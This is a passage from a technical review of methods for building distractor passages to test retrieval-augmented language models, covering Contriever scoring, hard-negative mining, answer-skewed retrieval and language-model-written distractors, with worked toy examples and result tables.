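Wu and colleagues then used Contriever to score each grade of text, and the highest-ranked Wikipedia passage, against the question. From plots of the score distributions, they report that scores rise from unrelated to partially related to related information, and that related information scores are "comparable" to those of the top Wikipedia passage. They give no averages and no measure of how much the distributions overlap, so the second result is a visual judgement.

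The scores appear to be dot products, because the axis on the EntityQuestions plot runs from 0.6 to 1.6 and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

The rise in scores across the grades is more convincing because the selection method favors unrelated text. Each unrelated text is the highest-scoring of several thousand candidates, while a partially related text only has to meet a condition on names. Since unrelated text still scores lowest, Contriever's scores must depend a good deal on whether a text is about the right subject.

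The way Contriever summarises a text may also explain the middle grade's position. According to the model's download page, Facebook's *contriever-msmarco*, users should obtain an embedding by mean pooling, which averages the vectors that the network produces for each token. If the Erving paragraph alone scored 1.2 and an equally long Baltimore paragraph alone scored 0.6 (invented figures), the joined text would score about 0.9. This is only approximate because the network processes the two paragraphs together, so each affects the other's vectors. Some of the gap between partially related and related information may therefore come from joining a paragraph about a city to one about a person. Scoring the Erving paragraph separately would settle this.

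Wu and colleagues also counted which of the three written variants scored highest for each question. On EntityQuestions, the variants scored highest on 40%, 31% and 29% of questions, so no single style of writing accounts for the high scores. These shares don't measure how large the differences in score were.

### The comparison with the top Wikipedia passage

A passage comparable to the top Wikipedia passage is not necessarily comparable to one that answers the question, because the top passage itself may lack the answer. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Contriever's top passage contained a correct answer for only 42% of PopQA questions. Even that figure may overstate how often the passage answers the question, since it counts any passage that contains the answer string.

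Related information therefore scores about as high as the Wikipedia passages that Contriever ranks first, which is the right comparison for judging whether a system would retrieve it. The result does not show that related information scores as high as gold passages, because Wu and colleagues did not split the Wikipedia passages into those with and without the answer. Those with the answer might score higher than the related information.

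Similar distributions also don't show how the related text ranks on each question. Suppose that the top Wikipedia passages for three questions score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the related texts for the same questions score 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0. The two sets of scores are identical, and the related text ranks first on two questions, but on the third it scores 0.4 below the top Wikipedia passage and might miss the top ten. This matters in practice with dot products, because the length of a question's embedding scales every score for that question, so a score of 1.2 may be excellent for one question and mediocre for another.

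A more direct test would add each written paragraph to the 21 million passages, run the search and record the paragraph's rank. Retrieval would be easier than Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests, because a distractor only has to outscore the tenth passage to reach a model that uses ten. Their evidence makes it likely that many related texts would be retrieved, but it doesn't show what share.

### One retriever in both roles

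Contriever both supplied the candidates and scored them, and this circularity affects the grades differently. The top Wikipedia passage benefits most from Contriever's particular biases, because it scored highest of 21 million passages. Unrelated information benefits in the same way, but from a smaller pool. Another retriever would probably rank both somewhat lower. Related information benefits much less, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote it without seeing any scores. If it scores about as high as the top Wikipedia passage, the circularity does not explain its high score.

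The circularity limits how far the result extends to other search systems. BM25, DPR or a newer embedding model might rank the same texts in a different order. The lack of a reranker is particularly important because Wu and colleagues justify their construction by pointing to advanced systems that filter out weak passages, but they measure their text only with a first-stage retriever. A cross-encoder might give a paragraph about a charity event a lower score because it doesn't include Erving's birthplace.

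It also matters which version of Contriever computed the similarity scores. The version tuned on MS MARCO probably retrieved the passages, but either version could have computed the scores.

If the tuned version did both the retrieval and the scoring, the top Wikipedia passage is a demanding standard, because no passage in the collection scores higher by the same measure. If the original version did the scoring, the standard is less demanding, because another passage in the collection may have scored higher. The published scoring code or a rerun with both versions could show which was used.

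### The best of three

When Wu and colleagues show a model a single piece of related information, they use whichever of its three variants has the highest similarity score. This is sensible because a retriever with all three in its collection would also rank that one first. But it raises the similarity scores of the text used in the test. If the three scores for a question were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the highest would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

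Wu and colleagues do not say whether their plotted distribution for related information includes all three variants or only the selected ones. If it includes only the selected ones, an average written paragraph scores lower than the plot suggests, and using the same recipe to generate just one paragraph per question is unlikely to match the plotted scores.

The rule also complicates the main comparison between grades, in which most tested models gave up their own answers more often for related text than for the other two. Related text had three chances to produce a high-scoring paragraph, while partially related text had one. Picking a variant at random would remove that difference. Reporting each variant separately would too, and would also show which of the two mistakes models make. When Wu and colleagues test three pieces of related information at once, they use all the variants, so they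 don't select one.

### Questions that fit the recipe

Every step depends on a triple of subject, relation and object. The subject is needed to check that a passage names the right person. The relation is needed to find similar questions, which supply wrong answers of the right type, such as another city when the answer is a city. A single known object is needed to confirm that the answer is missing from a passage.

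This is why the construction works on PopQA and EntityQuestions, whose questions were generated from triples, but does not transfer easily to real search queries. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduces PopQA partly because the varied phrasing in Natural Questions makes the relation hard to identify. A question such as "why do leaves change colour" has no obvious triple. A language model could extract triples from the queries that have one, but its errors would enter the test at the first step.

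Even with a triple, the recipe works better for some relations than for others. "Where is [subj] located?" appears in the EntityQuestions set under two relations, and it can have several correct answers because places lie inside other places. If the key listed "Maryland" for a building and the highest-scoring wrong object were "Baltimore", both answers could be right. Removing questions with many listed answers would not catch this, because the key might list only one.

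Names are also a problem, because a Wikidata triple identifies one entity but the question contains only its name. Wu and colleagues include the question "Who was the screenwriter for The Man?" The paragraphs from GPT-4 Turbo treat *The Man* as a political drama of the 1960s and connect it with the writer Gore Vidal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering from memory, described a comedy released in 2005 and named Jim Piddock. The distractor and the model's own answer concern different films, so a switch from Piddock to Vidal may partly reflect a different interpretation of which film the question means. Adding a year or a director to the question would remove the ambiguity but depart from the dataset's template.

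## Selecting distractors from real text

A test builder who has questions and answers but no triples can take distractors from the collection. The simplest method is to run each question through a retriever, remove every passage that contains the answer, and keep the highest-ranked remaining passage. This works for any question with a known answer, and each distractor is text that a real search returned.

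Amiraz and colleagues apply it to the December 2018 version of Wikipedia with a dense retriever called E5-base, and filter the results with their string match and entailment test. They first removed 74 of 2,000 questions from Natural Questions and 163 of 1,000 from WebQuestions, a set drawn from Google's search suggestions, because the retriever found no relevant passage for them and some of the experiments needed one. The remaining sample therefore leans towards easier searches and leaves out the cases in which a deployed model would receive only distractors.

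Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, need many more distractors per question because they fill prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They retrieve passages with BM25 and use GPT-4o-mini to remove any that contain the answer, even in paraphrase. They also make all passages roughly 100 to 150 tokens long, so that the gold passage does not stand out by its length. Checking for a known answer is a narrower task than judging relevance, so their filter probably discards fewer true distractors than the relevance screens that Alaofi and colleagues tested.

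Filling a prompt of that length with only distractors takes about a thousand of them. If they all come from one question's BM25 list, the last ones rank around 1,000th and are probably much less related to the question than the first. On HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the filter can also keep a piece of evidence as a distractor, because a passage that supplies only the first fact doesn't contain the final answer.

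### What each retriever finds

BM25 and dense retrievers make different mistakes, so they supply different distractors. Karpukhin and colleagues give two examples comparing BM25 with DPR, a dense retriever. For "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", BM25 ranked first a passage about British Cycling, which repeats "England" and "Ireland" but mentions no sea. DPR found the article on the Irish Sea. For "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 matched the rare name and found the right actor, Paul Kaye. DPR returned a biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who once played the explorer Thor Heyerdahl.

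Both wrong passages would pass an answer filter, but they would make different test items. The cycling passage mentions no body of water that a model could give as its answer, while the biography names an actor, which is a wrong answer of the right type.

BM25 and dense retrievers can rank largely different distractors highly. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) compared negatives from several sources with the 100 non-answering passages that a dense retriever scored highest on web queries. The overlap was 15% for BM25 negatives and zero for random passages. A test built with BM25 would therefore miss most of the distractors that a dense retriever passes to a language model.

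Dense retrievers also select different distractors from one another. Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, used four of them to select four hard negatives each for the same questions. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages in the two lists. Two lists of four score 0.14 if they share one passage and 0.33 if they share two. Pairs of models scored between 0.11 and 0.28 on Natural Questions, and at most 0.09 on questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Some of this difference may come from filtering, since each model used its own scores to remove suspected false negatives.

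Adding a reranker moves relevant passages up, but Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages left near the top were more distracting on average than those left there without reranking. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker rank highly is more likely to mislead the language model too. Test builders can therefore get harder items with little extra work by reranking before filtering.

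### Hard negatives in retriever training

Researchers used retrieve-and-filter to train retrievers before they used it to build tests. In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues added one BM25 hard negative per question when training DPR. This raised the share of Natural Questions development questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. Adding a second hard negative did not help further.

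Training on BM25 negatives may lead a dense retriever to imitate word matching. ANCE, a method by Xiong and colleagues, avoids this by searching the whole collection with the retriever being trained and drawing negatives from the top 200 results. The search has to be repeated as the retriever changes. Encoding one collection took ten hours, so a second process does it in the background while training continues. Xiong and colleagues report results on MS MARCO as mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. It was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 with ANCE.

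Searching harder for negatives also turns up more unlabelled answers. In *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) cite an estimate from work on the retriever RocketQA that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages in MS MARCO are relevant. This is far above the rate of roughly one in twenty implied by Thakur and colleagues' relabelling, probably because RocketQA's figure covers the very top of the list, where answers are concentrated. To remove these passages, RocketQA's developers rescored the candidates with a cross-encoder and dropped the suspected answers, which is accurate but slow.

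Moreira and colleagues proposed a cheaper rule, positive-aware mining, which uses the gold passage's score as a yardstick. It keeps a candidate p as a negative for question q only if

$$s(q,p) < 0.95\; s(q,p^{+})$$

where s is the similarity score and p⁺ is the gold passage. They trained the same retriever on negatives chosen by five rules and averaged its nDCG@10 over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA.

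| Rule for choosing four negatives | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring candidates | 0.5407 |
| Skip the first ten candidates | 0.5695 |
| Drop candidates that score above 0.7 | 0.5759 |
| Drop candidates that score within 0.05 of the gold passage, or higher | 0.5835 |
| Drop candidates at or above 95% of the gold passage's score | 0.5856 |

Removing the top candidates by any of these rules gives most of the gain, and the last two rules are nearly tied. Llama 3.1 70B, used as a judge, labeled 38.8% of the unfiltered negatives for Natural Questions and 47% for Stack Exchange as relevant to the question. Positive-aware mining cut these rates by 57% and 50%, to about 17% and 24%. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still uses the same 95% threshold to train models that retrieve images of pages.

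In the same experiments, BM25 negatives produced a worse retriever (0.5002) than random ones (0.5248), which contradicts the earlier work and surprised Moreira and colleagues. The results may differ because Karpukhin and colleagues checked their BM25 negatives for the answer string, while Moreira and colleagues relied on the score threshold, which may work poorly with BM25's scores.

### Keeping what trainers discard

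With the toy vectors from the first section, positive-aware mining discards the distractor and keeps the random passage. The gold passage scored 0.96, so the threshold is 0.912. The distractor scored 0.92, which is above the threshold, and the random passage scored only 0.09. The rule uses only scores, so it can't distinguish a high-scoring distractor from a second passage that contains the answer.

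That is a reasonable trade for someone training a retriever, because there are plenty of other candidates and checking them all would take a lot of compute. The main training run for *NV-Retriever* had 728,160 examples, so checking 20 candidates for each would take about 14.6 million model calls. Checking 20 candidates for each question in a 2,000-question test would take only 40,000.

The test builder's position also differs because the test needs the near misses. Amiraz and colleagues point out that a known answer allows a more accurate filter than a score threshold, so they can keep any passage that passes the filter, however high it scores. The filter can still miss an answer, and the rates above suggest that this risk is greatest at the top of the ranking. It is therefore better to have a person read a passage that scores near or above the gold passage than to delete it because of its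 score.

Published files of hard negatives can therefore be a bad source of test distractors. In a file mined with the 95% rule, the retriever used for mining scored every negative below the gold passage, so a test built from that file leaves out every case in which that retriever ranks a distractor above the gold passage.

*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), which describes the same relabelling as Thakur and colleagues, drops a question from the training data if more than seven of its negatives turn out to be relevant, because the question is probably ambiguous. Its example is "what color is amber urine?" A test builder who finds answers throughout the candidate list has much the same reason to drop the question.

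### Searching away from the answer

For some questions, passages with the answer fill the top of the list and the filter leaves little behind. Amiraz and colleagues therefore tried changing the search itself. Their answer-skewed retrieval leaves the passage embeddings as they are and moves the question's embedding away from the answer's. The first version subtracts the answer:

$$q_{\text{sub}} = q-\lambda a$$

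Here q is the question's embedding, a is the embedding of the correct answer, and λ sets how hard to push. The effect on a passage p is easiest to see by multiplying out the dot product:

$$(q-\lambda a)\cdot p \;=\; q\cdot p-\lambda\,(a\cdot p)$$

Each passage's score is its ordinary similarity to the question minus λ times its similarity to the answer, so a passage has to be similar to the question and dissimilar to the answer to score highly.

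The second version subtracts only the question's projection on the answer, which is the part of the question's embedding that points in the answer's direction:

$$q_{\text{proj}} = q-\lambda\,\frac{q\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\,a$$

With λ = 1, the new question vector is at right angles to the answer's embedding, so moving a passage's embedding along the answer's direction doesn't change its score.

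Suppose the answer in the toy example, New York City, has the embedding a = (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The question's embedding is q = (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Then q · a is 0.40, and the squared length of a is 0.83. With λ = 1, subtraction changes the question's embedding to (0.7, 0.4, −0.6). Projection subtracts only about 0.48 (0.40/0.83) times the answer vector, which gives roughly (0.75, 0.45, −0.13).

| Passage | Similarity to question | Similarity to answer | Score after subtraction | Score after projection |
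|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Distractor | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random passage | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

The distractor now outranks the gold passage under both formulas. The answer filter is still necessary, because the gold passage scores far above the random one and would still rank near the top when searching a collection with few passages about Erving.

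The two formulas are the same operation at different strengths. Projection with λ = 1 gives the same vector here as subtraction with λ = 0.48. Unlike subtraction, projection adjusts the strength to each question, making it greater when the question and answer have more in common.

Retrieve-and-filter, the ordinary method, finds the passage most similar to the question among all those that pass the filter, provided it searches far enough down the list. With the same retriever and filter, a skewed search can therefore return only that passage or one less similar to the original question.

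A fourth toy passage shows how this happens. Let its embedding be (0.8, 0.3, −0.3), with a negative value on the answer axis. It scores 0.70 against the original question, well below the distractor's 0.92. Its similarity to the answer is −0.16, so subtraction raises its score to 0.86 and puts it ahead of the distractor, at 0.79. Subtraction rewards a passage for pointing away from the answer, even if that makes it a worse match for the question. (Projection, being weaker here, gives it 0.78 and leaves the distractor in front.)

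Pushing the search away from the answer probably has a second drawback. An embedding of "New York City" represents a city as well as that particular city, and is likely to resemble an embedding of "Baltimore". The search would then also move away from passages about other cities, which are the ones that suggest a wrong answer.

Passages from answer-skewed retrieval distracted models less, on average, than passages from standard retrieval, with or without a reranker. To set the strength of the skew, λ, Amiraz and colleagues tested three values on 700 questions. At λ = 0.5, the search returned almost the same passages as before. At λ = 2, the results drifted off topic, and their average distracting effect was only 0.08 for subtraction and 0.19 for projection. They chose subtraction with λ = 1.

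The skewed search offers variety, which can produce stronger or weaker distractors. For a question about the first airbag in a car, whose correct answer is "during the 1970s", standard retrieval found a passage about patents from the early 1950s. The skewed search with a reranker found one saying that in 1987 the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. Six of the seven models were more likely to answer from the Porsche passage than from the patent passage. But for the question of who started "roses are red", the skewed search moved away from the poet Edmund Spenser and found a passage about a 1962 pop song with the same words in its title. Llama-3.1-8B almost always declined to answer from that passage.

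### Small collections and inherited habits

Amiraz and colleagues note that in a small collection, a topic may appear in only one document, which leaves no distractor for many questions. A typical case is a repair manual with one page per fault. Once the filter removes the right page, the retriever returns a page about a different fault, so the top-ranked passage after filtering is not always a close match. Comparing its score with the gold passage's would expose the weak cases. Skewing doesn't help, because it searches the same collection.

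The other limit is that selected text reflects the biases of the method that selected it. BM25's bias toward repeated words is obvious from its formula, but models that need more compute share it to some extent. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested six rerankers based on language models in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*. For each question, they subtracted the best BM25 score among the other passages from the best among the gold passages. The rerankers did well when the difference was high but often failed when it was strongly negative, meaning that some wrong passage matched the question's words much better than any gold passage did.

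The problem was clearest on DRUID, a set of fact-checked claims with evidence retrieved from the web. BM25 ranked a gold passage first for 66% of claims, and the best rerankers did so for only 73%. All six rerankers agreed with BM25's ranking more often than with the gold labels, but DRUID has so few passages per claim that much of this agreement could be chance. A prompt adapted to fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 73% to 83%, and GPT-4o then agreed with the gold labels more often than with BM25.

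A test built with such a reranker would contain many distractors that share the question's wording and too few that are close in meaning but worded differently. A language model that had learned to discount passages that repeat the question's wording could look more robust than it is. Taking the top surviving passage from each of several retrievers reduces the dependence on any one of them, and the low agreement that Moreira and colleagues measured means that each list would contribute many passages that the others miss. The choice is simpler for a test of one deployed system, because the distractors that matter are the ones its own retriever returns.

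## Writing distractors with a language model

A search returns only text that somebody has already written, so a test built from retrieved distractors is limited to what its collection contains. A small manual may have no passage that almost answers a given question, and Wikipedia may have none for a question about an obscure musician. A language model can write the missing passage. In *RAGShaper*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) write distractors to train search agents (language models that search in several steps) because, they say, text that closely resembles the evidence but gets the fact wrong may not exist.

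Writing distractors also lets the test builder choose one kind of error and repeat it across every question. The errors in retrieved distractors depend on the collection, so one question may get a distractor with the wrong person and the next may get one with an old date. However, Amiraz and colleagues accept that retrieved passages are closer to what a deployed system receives. They value written ones for small collections and for kinds of distractor that searches rarely find.

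### Four types of error

Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 write four types of distractor, one passage of each type per question. Each type has its own few-shot prompt, which first shows the model two worked examples, one about the city where the Petronas Towers stand and one about the length of the Amazon. The prompt then gives the question with its correct answer and asks for a title of three or four words and a text of three or four sentences. Unlike Wu and colleagues' prompt, all four prompts forbid including the correct answer in the passage.

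The sentences about Erving in this table are illustrations, not output from the experiment. The related-topic sentence is true, and the others are made up.

| Type | What the prompt asks for | Illustration for the Erving question |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | A true paragraph that begins with the question's subject and moves on to a similar one | Julius Erving won the 1983 NBA title with the Philadelphia 76ers. His teammate Moses Malone was born in Petersburg, Virginia. |
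| Hypothetical | Imagined or past circumstances in which the answer would be different | Had his parents moved to Baltimore in 1949, Julius Erving would have been born there. |
| Negation | A wrong answer, with a disclaimer that it is wrong | Contrary to what some fans believe, Julius Erving was not born in Baltimore. |
| Modal statement | A wrong answer, with a disclaimer that it is a guess | One sportswriter thought that Julius Erving might have been born in Baltimore. |

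Wu and colleagues' ban on claims about Erving's birthplace would rule out every row but the first. The related-topic prompt is also the only one that requires correct facts. Its example for the Amazon question gives the length of the Nile, which is a true answer to a related question. The hypothetical example describes the Amazon about 11 million years ago, when it was supposedly no more than 500 kilometres long.

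Claude did not always write the type of passage that the prompt requested. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* that misled Falcon-3-3B came from the modal prompt, but it is a negation because it states that the claim is "not actually correct". The hypothetical passage for the *One Piece* question describes talks with Asian broadcasters in 2003 and gives no different date for Cartoon Network. Comparisons between the types, such as the finding that related-topic passages distract models least, are therefore comparisons between four prompts. A builder who wants to study the errors themselves would need someone to label each passage after Claude writes it.

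The titles of Claude's passages are another weakness, because a language model might learn from the title alone which passage to rely on. Retrieved passages have the titles of Wikipedia articles, such as "Airbag" or "One Piece", while Claude's titles, such as "Classic Songs in Films" and "One Piece TV History", read more like blog headings. Copying the title of a retrieved passage on the same subject would remove that clue.

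### Changing one condition

A more systematic way to design an error is to start from what the question requires. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, a study of written negatives for training retrievers, treat a question q as a list of K requirements, r₁ to r_K. A document d is relevant only if it meets all of them:

$$\text{Rel}(q,d)=1 \iff \phi_1(d,r_1)=\phi_2(d,r_2)=\dots=\phi_K(d,r_K)=1$$

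Here φ is 1 if the document meets a requirement and 0 otherwise. A changed-constraint distractor meets every requirement except one. For example, if the question is about a company's 2024 financial report, the same company's 2025 report is a distractor of this kind because only the year is wrong.

That example comes from Tao and colleagues, who call such a document a "Doppelgänger". They use the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which searches a knowledge base outward from a starting topic and writes at least five distractors along the way. For a Doppelgänger, the model is instructed to write a neighbouring edition of a real document, changing one value, keeping the rest similar and making the edition explicit. Three other types suit multi-step questions. One claims a direct link between two facts that are really connected through a third, another contains only part of the answer, and the last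 is an opinion piece with a factual error.

Zhang and colleagues break a requirement by replacing the entity with a related one, shifting the document to a neighbouring topic, or changing a condition such as a date, place or quantity. For the Erving question, the first method would give a passage on where Bonaparte was born, and the second a passage on where Erving played. The third is hard to apply because the question sets no date or edition. It suits questions with several conditions, which are rare in a set of one-line questions like PopQA.

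*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea but finds distractors on the web instead of generating them. Its 144 questions have answers that change over time. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites each question with one condition altered, for example "in the United States" in place of "worldwide", and searches the web for pages that answer the altered version. One question is about who has won the Album of the Year award most often, and its answer was once a tie between two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea. A distractor page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists.

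Because the pages are real, this method is as realistic as retrieval, and it keeps most of the control that comes with writing distractors. A second model, GPT-5.4, reads each page and checks that it supports a wrong answer of the right type, does not answer the original question and does not support the correct answer. Hu and colleagues prefer pages newer than the gold page, because otherwise a model could answer correctly by always choosing the newest page. The method depends on such pages existing. When the search finds too few with exactly one changed condition, Hu and colleagues accept looser matches and record this.

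### Stating the difference in the text

A changed-constraint distractor is fair only if a careful reader can see what has changed. Tao and colleagues require this of the language model that writes their distractors. Their example of a bad pair is "Founded in 2015" and "Founded in 2016" with no other context. A good pair is an audited annual report for 2015 and a preliminary draft for 2016.

With the bad pair, even a perfect reader with no outside knowledge can only guess, and would be right half the time. A model that scored 50% on such items would look badly distracted even though it had made no reading error. A model that remembered the founding date would score higher without being any better at resisting distractors.

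The question has to name the condition too. If it asks only for "the company's revenue", labelling the documents 2015 and 2016 does not help. Tao and colleagues therefore write the question last, after the evidence and distractors exist, and have the model record what distinguishes the misleading document from the evidence. A builder who starts from an existing question set can't do this and has to look for questions whose wording already rules out the distractor.

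Their own data do not always follow the rule. One question asks for the official name of element 115, which is moscovium. One of its distractors is a counterfactual document, because it states as fact that the international chemistry union approved the name "Davyum" in 2016 and nothing in the sentence marks it as false. The agent rejected it only because other documents contradicted it.

Hu and colleagues deliberately write counterfactual documents, a separate category they call fabrication. GPT-5.4 proposes exact replacements in a section of a gold page, such as a different name or number, and any other edits needed to keep the page consistent. A program applies the edits, and a second call to the model confirms that the page now supports only the wrong answer. The edited text must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to the original.

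Minimal editing avoids the problem of style, since nearly every word still comes from a real page. The 0.90 floor is a weak safeguard for a high retrieval score, because it compares the edited page with the original rather than with the question. If the gold page has a cosine of 0.60 with the question, an edited page that meets the floor could in principle have a cosine as low as 0.19. A small edit is unlikely to lower it that much, but only scoring the edited page against the question can confirm this.

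The test includes up to five fabricated pages per question, and the prompt allows them to repeat the same wrong answer. In one condition, invented web addresses such as totally-real-news.info mark these pages as suspect. In the other, Hu and colleagues hide all addresses, so a fabricated page may differ from the gold page only in its answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly with only the gold pages, 43.1% with the full mix of distractors and visible addresses, and 34.0% with the addresses hidden. Some of the drop from 43.1% to 34.0% may come from questions that can no longer be answered from the text alone. Two annotators checked 30 random questions and found none in which the distractors kept them from identifying the correct answer, though Hu and colleagues do not rule out such cases among the other questions.

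### Results from training retrievers

Researchers have studied written negatives more closely in retriever training than in tests. The results conflict, and the reasons are useful to people who build tests.

In *SyNeg*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reported gains from adding hard negatives written by GPT-4o to training. Their prompt gives GPT-4o a query, its gold passage and a definition of a hard negative, and the model reasons step by step before writing three negatives. The prompt also sets a subject area, a reading level and a length, some of which vary at random to prevent repetition. In training, each query gets one written negative alongside several retrieved ones. The project's roughly 84,000 generations cost about $550. At that rate, writing four distractors for each of 2,000 test questions, one per prompt, would cost about $50.

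Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, found the opposite. Four open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, each wrote five negatives for each of 10,000 queries sampled from MS MARCO. Sinha used these negatives to train a small encoder, DistilBERT, and tested it on ten collections. Zhang and colleagues reused the *SyNeg* prompting strategy, trained a retriever from Qwen3-0.6B and found that the written negatives usually made it worse.

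The table gives nDCG@10 for each kind of training data. Li and colleagues mined their negatives with the dense retriever BGE, and the others used BM25.

| Study and test set | Mined only | Written only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.811 | 0.776 | 0.824 |
| Li and colleagues, FiQA | 0.428 | 0.413 | 0.482 |
| Li and colleagues, Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.888 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
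| Sinha, average of ten sets | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.343 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MS MARCO in Chinese | 0.688 | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.559 | 0.068 | 0.554 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Natural Questions | 0.772 | 0.000 | 0.743 |
| Zhang and colleagues, TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.568 | 0.000 | 0.532 |

Used alone, negatives written by a language model did worse than mined ones in every row. Adding them to mined negatives helped in all of Li and colleagues' tests but in only one of Zhang and colleagues' four, and it did not improve Sinha's average.

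The gains in *SyNeg* are also smaller than its main comparison suggests, because that comparison is with retrievers that had no further training. On SciFact, BGE rose from 0.724 to 0.824, but training on mined negatives alone raised it to 0.811. On FiQA, the written negatives seem to help much more, but training on mined negatives alone lowered BGE's score from 0.450 to 0.428, so that baseline may have been poorly tuned.

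Training on written negatives alone reduced Zhang and colleagues' scores to almost nothing, probably because they began with a general language model that had to learn retrieval from these examples. Li and colleagues began with a working retriever, so the written negatives could do less harm. Sinha's encoder was also untrained for retrieval, but the training loss used the other passages in each batch as negatives too, which may have prevented a collapse.

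Sinha reports that the 14-billion-parameter writer, Phi4, produced better negatives than the 30-billion-parameter one (0.314 against 0.290). This result may be unreliable, because seven of the ten scores for Phi4 alone are identical to those for Phi4 combined with BM25, which looks like a copying error. It is safer to conclude only that negatives from all four writers scored lower than mined negatives.

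### Why the written negatives failed

Sinha measured the cosine similarity of written and mined negatives to the queries and the gold passages. The scores for written negatives were bunched near 1.0, while those for mined negatives covered a much wider range. The written negatives therefore gave a retriever little variety to train on. Sinha also suspects that some were so close to the gold passage that they bordered on false negatives.

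An example from Li and colleagues supports that suspicion. The HotpotQA question is what type of study the University of Cape Town and Queen's University have in common. The gold passage describes Cape Town as a public research university. One of GPT-4o's negatives describes Queen's the same way, so it supplies the other half of a plausible answer. Either a string match or an entailment test on one passage at a time could miss this.

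Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in 2,000 queries from the Chinese version of MS MARCO, each with 15 mined negatives and three written ones. They embedded all the texts and clustered them. About 24% of the written negatives fell into clusters that held no other kind of text, and no other kind formed clusters of its own. A language model then compared these isolated negatives with the rest. The isolated ones were more often too general, by 25 percentage points, and more often off topic, by 14 points. The better ones tended to replace a specific fact, such as a person or date, and stay close to the subject.

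When Zhang and colleagues repeated the generation three times, 1,085 queries had an isolated negative at least once, but only 281 had one every time. The drift is therefore largely random, so writing several candidates for a question gives a fair chance of at least one usable passage.

They found a second problem during training. A written negative initially had 1.34 times as much weight in the loss as a mined one, but less than 0.005 times as much by the last stage they report. They infer that the retriever had learned to recognise written passages by their style and could reject them without judging relevance. The evidence is indirect, since passages that were simply easy would also lose weight. But these passages did not look easy at first, as a separate, fixed encoder gave them an average similarity of 0.63 to the query, compared with 0.53 for mined negatives.

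Language models sometimes state in a distractor that it is about something other than the question. All three negatives that Li and colleagues print for a claim about the gene DGKK and hypospadias, a birth defect, contain such a statement. One ends with the comment that "it does not address the link between DGKK gene variants and hypospadias". GPT-4o had followed its instructions, but it also revealed this in the text. In a test, a sentence like that would signal to the model that it should abstain. The changed condition should appear as an ordinary detail, such as a year in a heading, without any comment on the question.

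Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model list the requirements the gold passage meets in answering the query, choose one to break, and write a new passage using real documents from the collection as a guide to style. This cut the share of isolated negatives from 24% to 3%. It also lowered the average similarity to the query from 0.63 to 0.52, almost the same as for mined negatives, because the new passages were no longer unusual.

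These negatives beat mined ones on all four test sets when combined with a change to the training loss that discourages the retriever from separating texts by source. On TriviaQA, for example, the scores were 0.590 and 0.568. Without the change to the loss, the TriviaQA score was 0.576, so better writing accounts for only part of the gain. When the improved negatives were used alone, the retriever still scored below 0.001 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

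### What a test builder can take from this

A negative that trains a retriever badly can still be a good test item. Training needs wrong passages at many distances from the query, so Sinha's narrow band is a defect there. But a narrow band suits a test of highly ranked distractors, provided that real top results lie in it. Tao and colleagues' results also leave open whether written distractors make good test items. Agents trained on their data with distractors averaged 48.8% exact answers on four question sets, compared with 33.8% for agents trained without them. That is good evidence that the distractors help in training, but the program always placed up to two written documents in the agent's first search result, whether or not they would have ranked above real ones.

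Style can also distort a test of a language model, even though the model doesn't learn from the test as a retriever learns from its training passages. If every distractor is machine-written and every gold passage comes from Wikipedia, a model that is already biased toward encyclopedic prose will look robust because of that bias. Mixing retrieved and written distractors makes style a weaker clue to which passage is gold. The builder can also repeat Zhang and colleagues' clustering check, which needs only an encoder and reveals written passages that cluster apart from the rest.

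None of these works carries out every step that a test needs, but their methods fit together into one procedure:

1. List the question's requirements and choose one to break. Give the language model the question, the correct answer it must avoid, and a few retrieved passages as a guide to style, length and title. Ask for several candidates, each with a note of the requirement it breaks.
2. Check each candidate for the answer with a string match and an entailment test. Have a second model or a person confirm that the passage states the changed condition and does not announce that it is off topic. Return rejected passages to the writer with the reason, as Hu and colleagues do.
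3. Score the survivors against the question with several retrievers, such as BM25, a dense retriever and a reranker, and score the real passages in the same way.
4. Keep the candidates that reach the range of the real top results.

For a system that reads ten passages, the bottom of that range is the score of the tenth real passage. If t is that score for retriever r, a written distractor d passes when

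$$s_r(q,d)\ \ge\ t_r(q)$$

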